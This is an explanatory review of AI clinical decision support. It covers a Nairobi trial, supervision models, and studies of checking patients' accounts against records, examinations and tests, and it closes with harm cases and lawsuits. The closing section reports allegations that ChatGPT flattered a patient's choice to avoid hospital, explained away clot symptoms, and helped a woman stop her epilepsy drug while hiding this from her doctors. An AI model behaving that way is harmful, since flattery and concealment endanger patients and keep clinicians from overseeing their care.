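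*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often has no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the software (52) or without it (51), so each officer's patients entered the trial as a group, or cluster. They did not assign patients individually because an officer would probably remember the software's advice when treating later patients without it.

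The officer took the history, examined the patient and typed notes into the electronic record as usual. The software processed the notes and produced advice automatically, with a red alert when something looked seriously wrong. Officers could ignore the advice. The model therefore received an account that a trained person had already questioned and could check against the physical examination, which is much better input than text typed by a patient.

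Between April and July 2025 the trial enrolled 9,691 patients, most of them with fevers or infections. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

| | With the software | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the software as without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference could be due to chance.

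The group with the software had slightly more treatment failures but came out ahead after adjustment, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the software saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to have a treatment fail for reasons unrelated to the software, the raw totals would make the software look worse. The adjusted figure compares officers within the same clinic. The estimate favoured the software in 14 of the 16 clinics, although no single clinic had enough patients to settle the question.

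Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, with an effect between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. Treatment failed less often than they had expected, so the trial had too few failures to detect a small effect. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the software. Zero such events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,600, by the rule of three. This limit is far lower than Boston's 3 in 100, but it covers only serious harm that a reviewer would trace to the advice, in clinics where an officer had examined the patient. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the result does not prove the two ways of working are equally safe.

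The software improved the notes. Experts who read 2,000 of them were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71) when the officer had used it. An earlier quality-improvement study of 40,000 visits in the same clinics, with an almost identical tool, also found more complete notes, and Agweyu and colleagues report that these were accompanied by fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. But a note can look just as good when the patient's history is false, and in the later study better notes did not lead to a measurable drop in treatment failures.

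### When clinicians ignore good advice

The Kenyan researchers also asked experts to review 1,000 cases in which the software had raised a red alert. The experts rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases.

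A clinician who can overrule a model can fail as a safeguard by following bad advice or by disregarding good advice. In these clinics, disregarding good advice was much more common. The experts may have judged the officers somewhat too harshly, since the officers saw the patients in person and may have noticed things that never got into the notes. But this is unlikely to explain most of the 716 choices that the experts faulted.

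This matters for misleading input because the clinician can find out that a patient's account is wrong. A software alert that the reported symptoms do not fit the measured blood pressure has no effect unless the clinician questions the patient again. The trial did not record how often an alert exposed a false history, though this would have been useful and the notes and alerts were both on file.

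### Other ways to supervise

In the Boston study, a physician watched one patient at a time, and another doctor then saw that patient as usual. Together the two almost certainly spent more time per patient than an ordinary visit takes. This is reasonable for a first study but impractical for a service with millions of patients. Brodeur and colleagues describe several arrangements others have tried that need less physician time.

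Alan Health, a company with a health advice line, has a physician rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, so an error can reach the patient shortly before a physician reviews it. The team behind Therabot, a mental health chatbot, monitored all its responses and contacted patients after an unsuitable reply or an immediate safety concern. In a test with simulated patients, a version of AMIE took the history, gave the patient no advice, and sent its diagnosis and plan to a physician, who made the decision. Of the three, only this arrangement has a person review a diagnosis before it reaches the patient. In all three, the reviewer can check the patient's account only by opening the health record or seeing the patient.

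In another trial that Brodeur and colleagues cite, patients talked to a language model before seeing a specialist. Consultations became more efficient, and care seemed better coordinated. These results provide little evidence about safety, because a specialist who starts from a false history could finish the visit sooner and still be wrong.

Xi (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of patients who used an AI platform without supervision to assess their own symptoms. The researchers looked at the care patients intended to seek and the care they received, and concluded that the platform reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of services. Following patients to see what they do is the right approach, but the Boston researchers could not take it because a physician spoke to each patient before the patient could act.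 The summary does not describe the platform as a language model, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

### What supervision hides

In Boston, clinic staff screened out emergencies, a supervisor watched each patient's chat with AMIE and corrected errors afterwards, and a clinic doctor saw the patient within days. The supervisor or the doctor could have caught AMIE's mistakes before they did any harm. This was the right way to treat the patients, but it means that the good outcome is evidence about the whole arrangement, and nobody can tell from it how much was due to AMIE.

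Supervision may also have changed what patients typed. Brodeur and colleagues think that knowing a physician was watching probably made patients less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. It may also have discouraged invented symptoms. But it could equally have made people less frank about drinking, sex or missed medicines, as the experiments with virtual interviewers suggest. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest, and such doubts give patients a reason to leave things out. Accounts that patients type at home, unsupervised, could be better or worse than those in Boston.

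The *Lancet* paper states that its evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", according to Hits Radio. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, the professional body for British family doctors, says the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without the supervising physicians and the conversation that followed each chat. The Kenyan trial cannot show this either, because an officer examined every patient and made every decision.

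Researchers could learn some of this without removing the supervisor. In Boston the supervisor spoke to patients straight after the chat, so the study did not record what patients would have done on AMIE's advice alone. A supervisor could ask each patient, "What are you going to do now, and how soon?", and write down the answer before correcting it. The difference between that answer and the supervisor's advice would measure the harm the supervisor prevented. Staff could also compare each history with the patient's record after the visit and count the false statements that neither AMIE nor the supervisor had noticed.

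## Tests of checking the patient's account against records, examination and laboratory results

Software can compare the patient's account with other sources during the conversation. Luo and colleagues called for such checks after their experiments with simulated patients, but did not test any. Other researchers have tested parts of this process, mainly comparing a patient's statements with a health record and choosing which examinations and tests to order.

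### What each source can confirm

A source can be used to check the patient's account only if it would probably look different were the account false. A troponin result meets this condition because it does not depend on what the patient says, but a note from last month cannot confirm the account if it repeats what the patient said then.

| Source | What it can confirm | How fast it goes out of date | Does it depend on the patient? |
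| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescription list | A clinician prescribed the medicine | Within a day, if he stops taking it | Not for the prescription, but only he knows whether he takes it |
| Pharmacy data | Somebody collected the medicine | Within weeks | Partly, since collecting tablets is not taking them |
| Allergy list | Somebody once recorded a reaction | Slowly | Often, because many entries began as a patient's memory |
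| Scan or operation report | He has a stent | Slowly | No |
| Today's examination | A stiff neck, a blood pressure | Within hours | Mostly not, though he has to say where it hurts |
| Blood or urine test | Heart damage, infection, a drug in the body | Hours to months | Not for the result, but often for its timing |
| A reading he types in | His temperature, if he measured it | Within hours | Yes |

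The sources at the top of the table are the easiest for a chatbot to reach but contain the least information about the patient's condition today. A missing entry in them is also weak evidence, so a checking program should treat it differently from an entry that conflicts with the patient's account.

### Verily's two streams

Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, describe a system that the health technology company Verily built for chatbots that talk to the same person over weeks or months. Chatbots with a memory usually replace an old fact when the user states a new one. If a patient denied an allergy, such a chatbot could delete the allergy from its memory. Verily's design keeps the patient's statements and the health record in two separate streams:

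1. After each message, a language model picks out anything new and adds, changes or deletes an entry in a dated list of the patient's statements.
2. A summary of the health record lists conditions, medicines, allergies and recent measurements, with dates and standard codes. The chatbot can read it but cannot change it.
3. The model compares each new statement with the summary and gives it one of four labels. *Agreement* means that the two match and *contradiction* that they conflict. A *gap* is something medically important that the record lacks, and *no clinical relevance* covers remarks such as a daily step goal.
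4. For a contradiction or a gap, the model rates the severity as low, medium or high, marks whether there is an immediate danger, and names the record entries involved.

In step 3 the model also considers the age of each entry. It gives a two-year-old medicine list less weight than a recent one, but gives an allergy full weight at any age. The allergy rule is a cautious default, although most people whose records list a penicillin allergy tolerate penicillin when doctors test them.

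The researchers tested the design on 432 real text-message sessions between 26 patients and human exercise coaches. They gave each patient an artificial health record because they did not have the real records, and used a language model to write 243 more sessions, each with a planted discrepancy. They marked 83 of these as safety-critical. In one test the system received correct summaries of the patient's statements, and in the other it had to extract the statements from the conversation.

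| Model and measure | Given correct statements | Extracting the statements itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, all discrepancies found | 84.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o, safety-critical ones found | 86.7% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4, all discrepancies found | 73.3% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4, safety-critical ones found | 80.7% | 66.3% |

Extraction errors lowered GPT-4o's score by 13.6 percentage points. It missed 11 of the 83 safety-critical discrepancies when given correct statements and 20 when working from the conversation. In one conversation, a patient with a peanut allergy on record mentioned peanut butter protein bars and added, "I'm not allergic to anything major". The extraction step stored only that the patient was considering a snack on walks, so the comparison step had nothing to compare with the allergy. A clinician reading only the extracted statements would also have missed the discrepancy.

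GPT-5.4, the newer model, wrote a cleaner list of statements but found fewer discrepancies because it had a higher threshold for labelling something a conflict. A developer who switches to a newer model therefore has to repeat the test.

The severity ratings matched the intended level in only 28% of the planted cases, while rating every case "low" would have matched 49%. Pugh and colleagues also report that 81.5% of the ratings were within one level of the intended one, but on a three-level scale, always answering "medium" would score 100% on that measure. A clinic could not safely use these ratings to decide which alerts to read first.

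The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because the records did not belong to the patients in the 432 real sessions. The system reported no contradictions and about 187 gaps in those sessions, close to one for every two. A manual review found real medical content behind the gaps, such as a change of medicine, but nobody can tell how many of them the patients' own records would have filled. The study also did not test whether the chatbot should respond to an alert by questioning the patient or notifying a clinician, and in Kenya clinicians often disregarded good alerts.

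### A patient who has stopped a blood thinner

Suppose a 70-year-old man tells a coaching chatbot, "I came off the warfarin, I was bruising all over." His record lists warfarin, which slows blood clotting, as an active medication for an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and cause a stroke.

The extraction step has to keep the drug's name and that the patient stopped taking it. If it stores only "patient is bothered by bruising", the check fails as it did with the peanut allergy. If it keeps both details, the comparison step should label the statement a contradiction, rate it high and mark it as an immediate danger.

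The label does not show which source is wrong, and here both may be right. "Active" means only that no clinician has ended the prescription. He is the better source on whether he takes the tablets, though the record is more reliable on why he needs them. A blood test called the INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots, can help to check whether he still takes warfarin. It is about 1 in most people and usually between 2 and 3 in those taking warfarin, and it returns to normal around five days after the last tablet. A normal result would support his statement. A raised one could mean that he still takes warfarin, stopped only two days ago or has liver disease.

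How much his statement needs checking depends on how it will be used. The chatbot can urge him to call his clinic today without checking, because the call does no harm if he has muddled his tablets. If he asks for something for a sore back, it should advise against ibuprofen until a clinician has confirmed whether he is still on warfarin, because taking the two together can cause serious bleeding. If he has a stroke next week, doctors may want to give him a clot-dissolving drug. That drug could kill him if warfarin is still thinning his blood, so they should measure his INR first, however sure he or his family may be.

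### Reading the record and questioning the patient

To check a patient's account against the record, an assistant must be able to use both. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* with PhysAssistBench, a set of 324 sessions made from real hospital records. In each session a physician makes four linked requests, and the assistant must decide when to search the record and when to question the patient. Another model marks each reply against a list of criteria.

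Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 14 models on this measure, met at least 60% of the criteria on all four requests in 23.5% of the English sessions and 26.9% of the Chinese ones. It passed about 68% of single English requests. At that rate, it would pass four independent requests in a row about 21% of the time, so the low session score seems to reflect its failure rate on single requests rather than a special weakness in long conversations.

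All 14 models scored lower on requests that required questioning the patient than on requests that needed only the record, by an average of 26.4 points. Du and colleagues conclude that communication with patients is a bottleneck. Part of the gap may come from the type of task, because every session starts with a simple search of the record, and models did best on such searches. A model with access to a record may also fail to open it. Among the requests that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in Chinese but failed in English, it had searched too little in 23% of cases.

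PhysAssistBench does not test whether the assistant verifies the patient's account. It bases the patient's replies on the same hospital admission as the record, so there are no planted conflicts between the two.

The same problem affects the best result on medication reconciliation, which means comparing lists of a patient's medicines from different sources and settling the differences. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a test copy of a hospital record system. MIRA interviewed simulated patients and entered their home medicines. It captured 95.2% of the medicines on the hospital's list, and 99.6% of its entries were correct. But the simulated patients answered from the hospital's own notes, so the result shows that MIRA can record a list accurately but not whether it would notice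 a medicine that the patient forgot.

Patients and doctors often leave medicines out of medication histories. In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, pharmacists identified 334 medicines among 65 newly admitted patients, for whom doctors had recorded 189. Of the 155 discrepancies, 72% were unintentional. A Jordanian trial, *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies*, found at least one unintentional discrepancy in half of its older patients, most often an omission. According to *REAMINAS*, emergency departments have particular trouble because patients may be too ill to answer and their family doctor's office is closed at night. An AI assistant that searched pharmacy data could help there, but it would need testing on patients whose own lists are incomplete.

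### Mistakes in the record

The medical records used to check a patient's account also contain errors. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients who could read their doctors' notes online. One in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of those who reported one thought it was serious. The mistakes patients considered very serious most often involved diagnoses, medical history, medicines, examination findings and test results. Some notes belonged to another patient or named the wrong side of the body.

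Only 22% of the people invited to the survey replied, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to reply. Other surveys give lower figures. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* cites one in which 17% of adult patients and parents had found an error, and in *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* the figure was 12.4% of 210 patients. The second article notes that some reported errors are disagreements between patient and clinician. For example, a man who believes his stent cured his heart disease would report that diagnosis as a mistake. On the other hand, patients can report only the errors they notice.

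The notes and tables in a patient's record can also differ. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 105 hospital notes with the tables in the same patients' records, which hold items such as prescriptions, measurements and laboratory results. Trained annotators checked 8,042 items from the notes and found no support in the tables for 2,195 of them (27%). The share was 42% in discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, and about 16% in physicians' and nurses' notes. Many of these items may be true facts that nobody entered in a table. Even so, a chatbot that reads only the tables and one that reads only the discharge summary could reach opposite results when checking the same statement.

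Language models can find some of these mismatches. The best system Kwon and colleagues tested, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 73% to 80% of the items correctly, depending on the type of note. Across all the models, the most common mistake was deciding before collecting enough evidence. This is dangerous in a checking program because a user can mistake an incomplete search for one that found no mismatch.

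### When the record repeats the patient

A check can also be circular. If the man with chest pain says he has no heart disease and an AI-written visit note records this, a chatbot that compares his account with the note will find that they agree. The agreement adds no evidence, because both statements come from him.

Likelihood ratios show how much harm this could do. In the earlier example of an unreliable symptom report, the report had a ratio of about 4.1 and raised the probability of disease from 5% to 18%. A program that counted a copy in the notes as a second, independent report would multiply the odds by 4.1 again and reach 47%. Counting a second copy would raise the probability to 79%, although the patient had reported the symptom only once.

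In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether models pass on unsupported statements that an earlier model wrote into a patient's record. They used records of 300 hospital admissions that predate language models. One model reworded a passage in each record and added a diagnosis that the record did not support, phrased as an open possibility. A second model then read all the notes and summarised the hospital stay.

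The added diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it does not, after subtracting cases in which it also appeared without the addition. For related diagnoses, the rate ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% across five other reading models. The rate fell to 10.2% when a different model wrote shorter additions. Standard scores of summary quality did not reflect the problem.

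The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% presented it as confirmed. This limits the danger, but a possible diagnosis can still lead to tests. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged the added diagnosis unsupported in 14. It carried over into the summary in 7 of those 14, and the clinician thought 5 of the 7 were likely to lead to needless tests or a change in treatment.

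The experiment covered one round of copying and used planted diagnoses, so it is indirect evidence about patients' claims. A flat denial such as "no heart disease" could be more misleading than the hedged diagnoses in the test, because it has no hedge for a later reader to preserve.

Record systems could reduce the problem by labelling each entry with its origin, such as "patient's statement", "clinician's observation" or "laboratory measurement". A checking program could then count all entries from the patient as one source. Verily's design does this for new statements, but it compares them with a record that may already contain the patient's earlier statements.

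### Models that must ask for examinations and tests

Examination and laboratory tests avoid most of this circularity. To see whether models use them well, researchers have built simulations that reveal a finding only when the model requests it. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an early one, first built for models that are now old. One language model plays the patient, and another supplies examination findings and test results on request. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 52% of cases when it had 20 exchanges and 25% when it had 10. Every test it ordered used up an exchange it could have spent on a question, so the limit penalised checking.

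*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters, each starting with two or three sentences about the patient. Questions cost $300 a visit, however many are asked, and each test costs what a large US health system charges for it.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost |
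| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 inside MAI-DxO, with limited spending | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 inside MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft program that has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One role looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another objects to expensive tests. The comparison with physicians puts the physicians at a disadvantage, because they could not look anything up or consult a specialist, and they saw only the 56 newest cases.

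In one simulated case, a question and a blood test together identified the poisoning of a patient who had secretly drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel noticed that the illness had begun in hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795. The question worked because the simulated patient answered truthfully. If he had denied it, the blood test could still have found the poison, but only if the panel had ordered it.

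Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA on more ordinary emergencies. It correctly diagnosed 88.9% of 574 real cases covering eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a clot in the lungs. On a subset of 311 cases, it diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four fully qualified specialists working under the same conditions. It requested a physical examination in 97% of the cases, and the specialists did so in 88%. In these simulations, nobody had to carry out the examinations that a model requested. The findings came mostly from written cases or real records, but in the benchmark by Nori and colleagues, a language model made up plausible results for requests that the original case did not cover.

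The MIRA study comes closest to testing these checks with misleading patients. In 80 cases, the researchers made the patient very anxious, convinced of being healthy, or convinced of having cancer, among other changes. Accuracy fell by 1 to 10 points, but no drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In MedDialBench, where models could not order tests, accuracy also fell by about 10 points when patients completely denied their findings. The two results are hard to compare because MIRA's patients still described their symptoms from the record. None of these studies gave the same misleading patients to the same model with and without access to tests, a comparison that would directly measure how much checking reduces the loss of accuracy.

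Repeating the diagnosis takes less work than checking the patient's account, but it only tests whether the model is consistent. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, ran a similar agent five times on each of 551 cases and measured how well its diagnoses agreed. In the 49.4% of cases with the strongest agreement, 98.9% of the diagnoses were right, which is about 3 errors in 272. The remaining cases contained nearly all the mistakes, so a hospital could send those to a doctor. However, a patient with a consistent false story could lead the model to the same wrong diagnosis five times, which would put the case in the group with the strongest agreement.

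### What a patient at home can show

A chatbot can ask someone at home to take a reading with a thermometer, blood pressure cuff or glucose meter, or to show a rash, a swollen leg or laboured breathing on camera. Some watches can record a simple heart tracing, which may reveal an irregular heartbeat but cannot rule out a heart attack. Someone at home cannot order a troponin test, and the chatbot cannot feel a hard abdomen or listen to the lungs.

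Home readings differ in how far they depend on the patient. A number he types in is part of his account, and he can misread it or make it up. A number the device sends directly does not depend on his report, though someone else may have worn the device. Even an honest patient's readings can mislead, because paracetamol can hide a fever and fingertip oxygen meters tend to read too high in people with dark skin. Home readings are therefore more useful for raising concern than for ruling out illness. A very low oxygen level is a good reason to seek help at once, but a normal temperature does little to rule out meningitis in someone with a severe headache and a stiff neck.

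### What checking costs

A chatbot cannot reasonably request a test to check every statement a patient makes, because tests cost money, take time and can give false alarms, and some expose patients to radiation. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test is positive in 95% of people with it and 5% of people without it. The test will flag 9 or 10 of the ill patients and about 50 of the healthy ones, so about five in six of the patients who test positive will face more tests for a disease they do not have.

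Ordering many tests at once has a similar effect. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood value so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. For each patient, the specialists requested roughly 10 recorded blood values and MIRA roughly 18. If the values varied independently, a healthy person would have a 40% chance of at least one abnormal result from 10 values and a 60% chance from 18. Real values tend to move together, which lowers both figures. Blood tests are also cheap, and MIRA did not order more scans than the doctors.

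None of the benchmarks fully penalizes a model for false alarms. Nori and colleagues included no healthy patients, and every patient in MIRA's diagnostic cases had one of the eight illnesses. Ferber and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 80 patients, 42 of whom could safely have gone home. MIRA admitted all 38 who needed a hospital bed and 9 of the 42 who did not. Admitting too many patients is better than sending home those who need a bed, but a hospital that admitted one in five patients who could safely go home would soon run short of beds.

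### Matching the check to the harm

The amount of checking, like the treatment threshold, should depend on the harm a wrong decision would cause. A practical rule is to consider what harm would result from acting on a false account from the patient, then require a check strong enough for that harm.

| Action | Harm if the account is false | Least check before acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send someone to emergency care | A wasted trip | None |
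| Suggest a mild medicine from a pharmacy | An allergic reaction or a clash with another drug | Allergy and medicine lists, plus a direct question about anything not on them |
| Tell someone with a worrying symptom to wait at home | A missed emergency | Direct questions about danger signs and any useful home reading, then an examination if doubt remains |
| Prescribe an opioid | Addiction or overdose | An examination and the database of controlled drugs |
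| Give a clot-dissolving drug | Fatal bleeding | A scan and, if the patient may take a blood thinner, a blood test |

Evidence used to check a patient's account has to be recent enough for the fact in question. A ten-year-old operation report is good evidence that a patient has a stent, but last week's medicine list is weak evidence of what the patient took this morning. The evidence also has to come from a source other than the patient, which rules out old notes that repeat what the patient said.

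When the patient's account conflicts with a record, examination or laboratory result, either could be wrong, so the conflict is a reason to question the patient again. If there is no time to resolve it, the safer choice is the action that would do the least harm whichever is right. For the man with chest pain, whose record shows a stent that he does not mention, that means calling an ambulance before asking him about the stent.

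## Incidents, lawsuits and services that act without a doctor

Consumer chatbots usually answer without checking anything, and some people have come to serious harm after using them for health advice. One of the best-known cases was reported by the doctors who treated the patient, and others come from undecided lawsuits. The same questions apply to each case: what the person told the chatbot, what was false or missing, what someone could have checked, and who acted on the answer.

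### Bromide in place of salt

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He did not at first mention taking any medicines or supplements. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that his physical examination and drug screen were normal but his blood tests were abnormal.

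The laboratory measured his chloride at 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal limit of 108. Doctors often check such a result by calculating the anion gap (sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate), which is normally a small positive number. His was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. A gap that far below zero suggests that one of the measurements is wrong. Large amounts of bromide, which is chemically similar to chloride, make the laboratory's chloride sensor read too high. After discussing the case with poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that he most likely had bromide poisoning. His bromide level turned out to be 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

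Once treatment had cleared his mind, the man explained that he had read that table salt was harmful and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Too much bromide can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and he had both. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

The doctors did not have a record of the conversation, so what he typed is unknown. They think ChatGPT probably suggested bromide in place of chloride for some other purpose, such as cleaning. If so, the conversation left out that he meant to eat it. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This shows that such an answer was possible, but it is weak evidence about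 the original conversation, because a chatbot's answers vary and depend on earlier messages.

The man also didn't tell the hospital about the bromide, but blood tests showed that his account was incomplete before he mentioned it. The chatbot had no test results to check and could only have asked him what the substitute was for. When asked about the case, OpenAI pointed to its terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

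### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him. The details below are allegations from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), in which his lawyers chose which parts of the conversations to quote.

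In June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home and typed his blood pressure readings into ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. Four days later he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. An ambulance crew examined him and told him he appeared stable. ChatGPT allegedly reassured him and diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend", and that staying in his recliner was the right way to recover. Once, when he could not stand, he crawled to the bathroom and sent a photograph of the floor between him and his chair, and ChatGPT explained how to get back.

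He alleges that ChatGPT later told him not to consider his condition serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. Hours before the embolism, he mentioned a tender groin, which can be a sign of a clot in the leg. It allegedly attributed the tenderness to his old gut and pelvic problems and called it "not something dangerous".

By this account, little of what Winters typed was false, and he also uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. Unlike in written tests of false premises, where the patient supplies the wrong diagnosis, here the chatbot allegedly supplied it and then interpreted each new symptom in light of it. When he reached hospital, one doctor rejected the diagnosis and described it as "self-diagnosed from the internet".

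The ambulance crew did examine Winters, but that was five weeks before he collapsed, and such an examination cannot rule out a clot in the lungs. A doctor who saw him in those weeks could have examined his legs, measured his oxygen and ordered a blood test or scan for clots. Winters decided to stay at home. Members of his church thought he should go to hospital, and ChatGPT allegedly told him that his choice was "incredibly brave".

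The cause of the clots is less clear than the complaint's opening suggests. His doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement, which would implicate the advice to stay in the recliner. But they also thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. In that case the first clots probably formed before he began staying in the recliner, and the chatbot's main failure was to explain away the dizziness, though the lack of movement may still have contributed to the embolism.

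CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. In October 2024 the chatbot told Winters to consult a health care provider about a numb thigh, but his lawyers allege that such disclaimers disappeared as he used it more. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* recommends keeping them visible throughout health conversations. That would be easy to do, though disclaimers had only a modest effect in the experiment with laypeople.

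Winters is also asking the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent auditors judge it safe, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. His experience is indirect evidence for that request, because he used an older, general product. His lawyers also refer to research on missed emergencies. If they mean the triage test of ChatGPT Health, that evidence is indirect too, because the emergencies missed in the test did not involve clots.

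### Wan v. OpenAI

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October. Colliander's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her seizure medicine and hide this from her doctors. She went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents also allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing her dose and so practised medicine without a licence.

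If the allegations are right, the chatbot had been told the most important fact and her doctors had not. Her health record would probably still have listed the full dose, so a program that compared it with her account would have found a contradiction in which she was right, as with the man who stopped taking warfarin. Her statement to the chatbot was true, so the danger did not come from misleading input. Doctors sometimes withdraw epilepsy medicines too, but they first weigh the patient's seizure history and can reverse the decision if seizures return. The safe response to a statement like hers is to explain the risk and urge the patient to call their neurologist, not to write a schedule. A drop in pharmacy collections or a blood test for lamotrigine could have alerted her doctors, if they had had a reason to look.

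The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to the family's law firm, which Colliander cites. Doctors use this term when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and they find no other cause. Roughly 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy die this way each year, including some who take their medicine, and people with frequent convulsive seizures are at higher risk. Stopping lamotrigine can bring seizures back, so the parents' claim is plausible, but the diagnosis alone cannot prove it. Even if stopping tripled the risk, so that it caused two in three of these deaths among people who had stopped, nobody could tell which deaths it had caused.

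OpenAI's answer to Winters, that ChatGPT does not replace professionals, would be a poor defence here if the chatbot did help her keep professionals out. The full conversation, which the court may eventually see, would show how she worded her requests and whether ChatGPT warned her.

### The Iowa attorney general's suit

Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, announced a suit against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The petition accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors, amid reports that ChatGPT has given false medical advice and encouraged violence or self-harm (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Seven other states are taking similar action. The claims extend well beyond medicine to ChatGPT's design and OpenAI's recent trouble with rogue AI agents (Campbell, 2026, *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are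 suing OpenAI for endangering children*).

The four questions have no single answer here, because the state is suing under its consumer fraud law rather than on behalf of one patient. The petition's examples of harm come from other people's lawsuits. In one, parents say that ChatGPT told their teenage son it was safe to combine certain drugs, and that the combination killed him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, and said that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available and that it has since strengthened its responses.

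The Iowa suit therefore adds no independent evidence about what happened to these families. It could produce new evidence, since each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. Bird could ask how often OpenAI has found dangerous medical answers in its logs.

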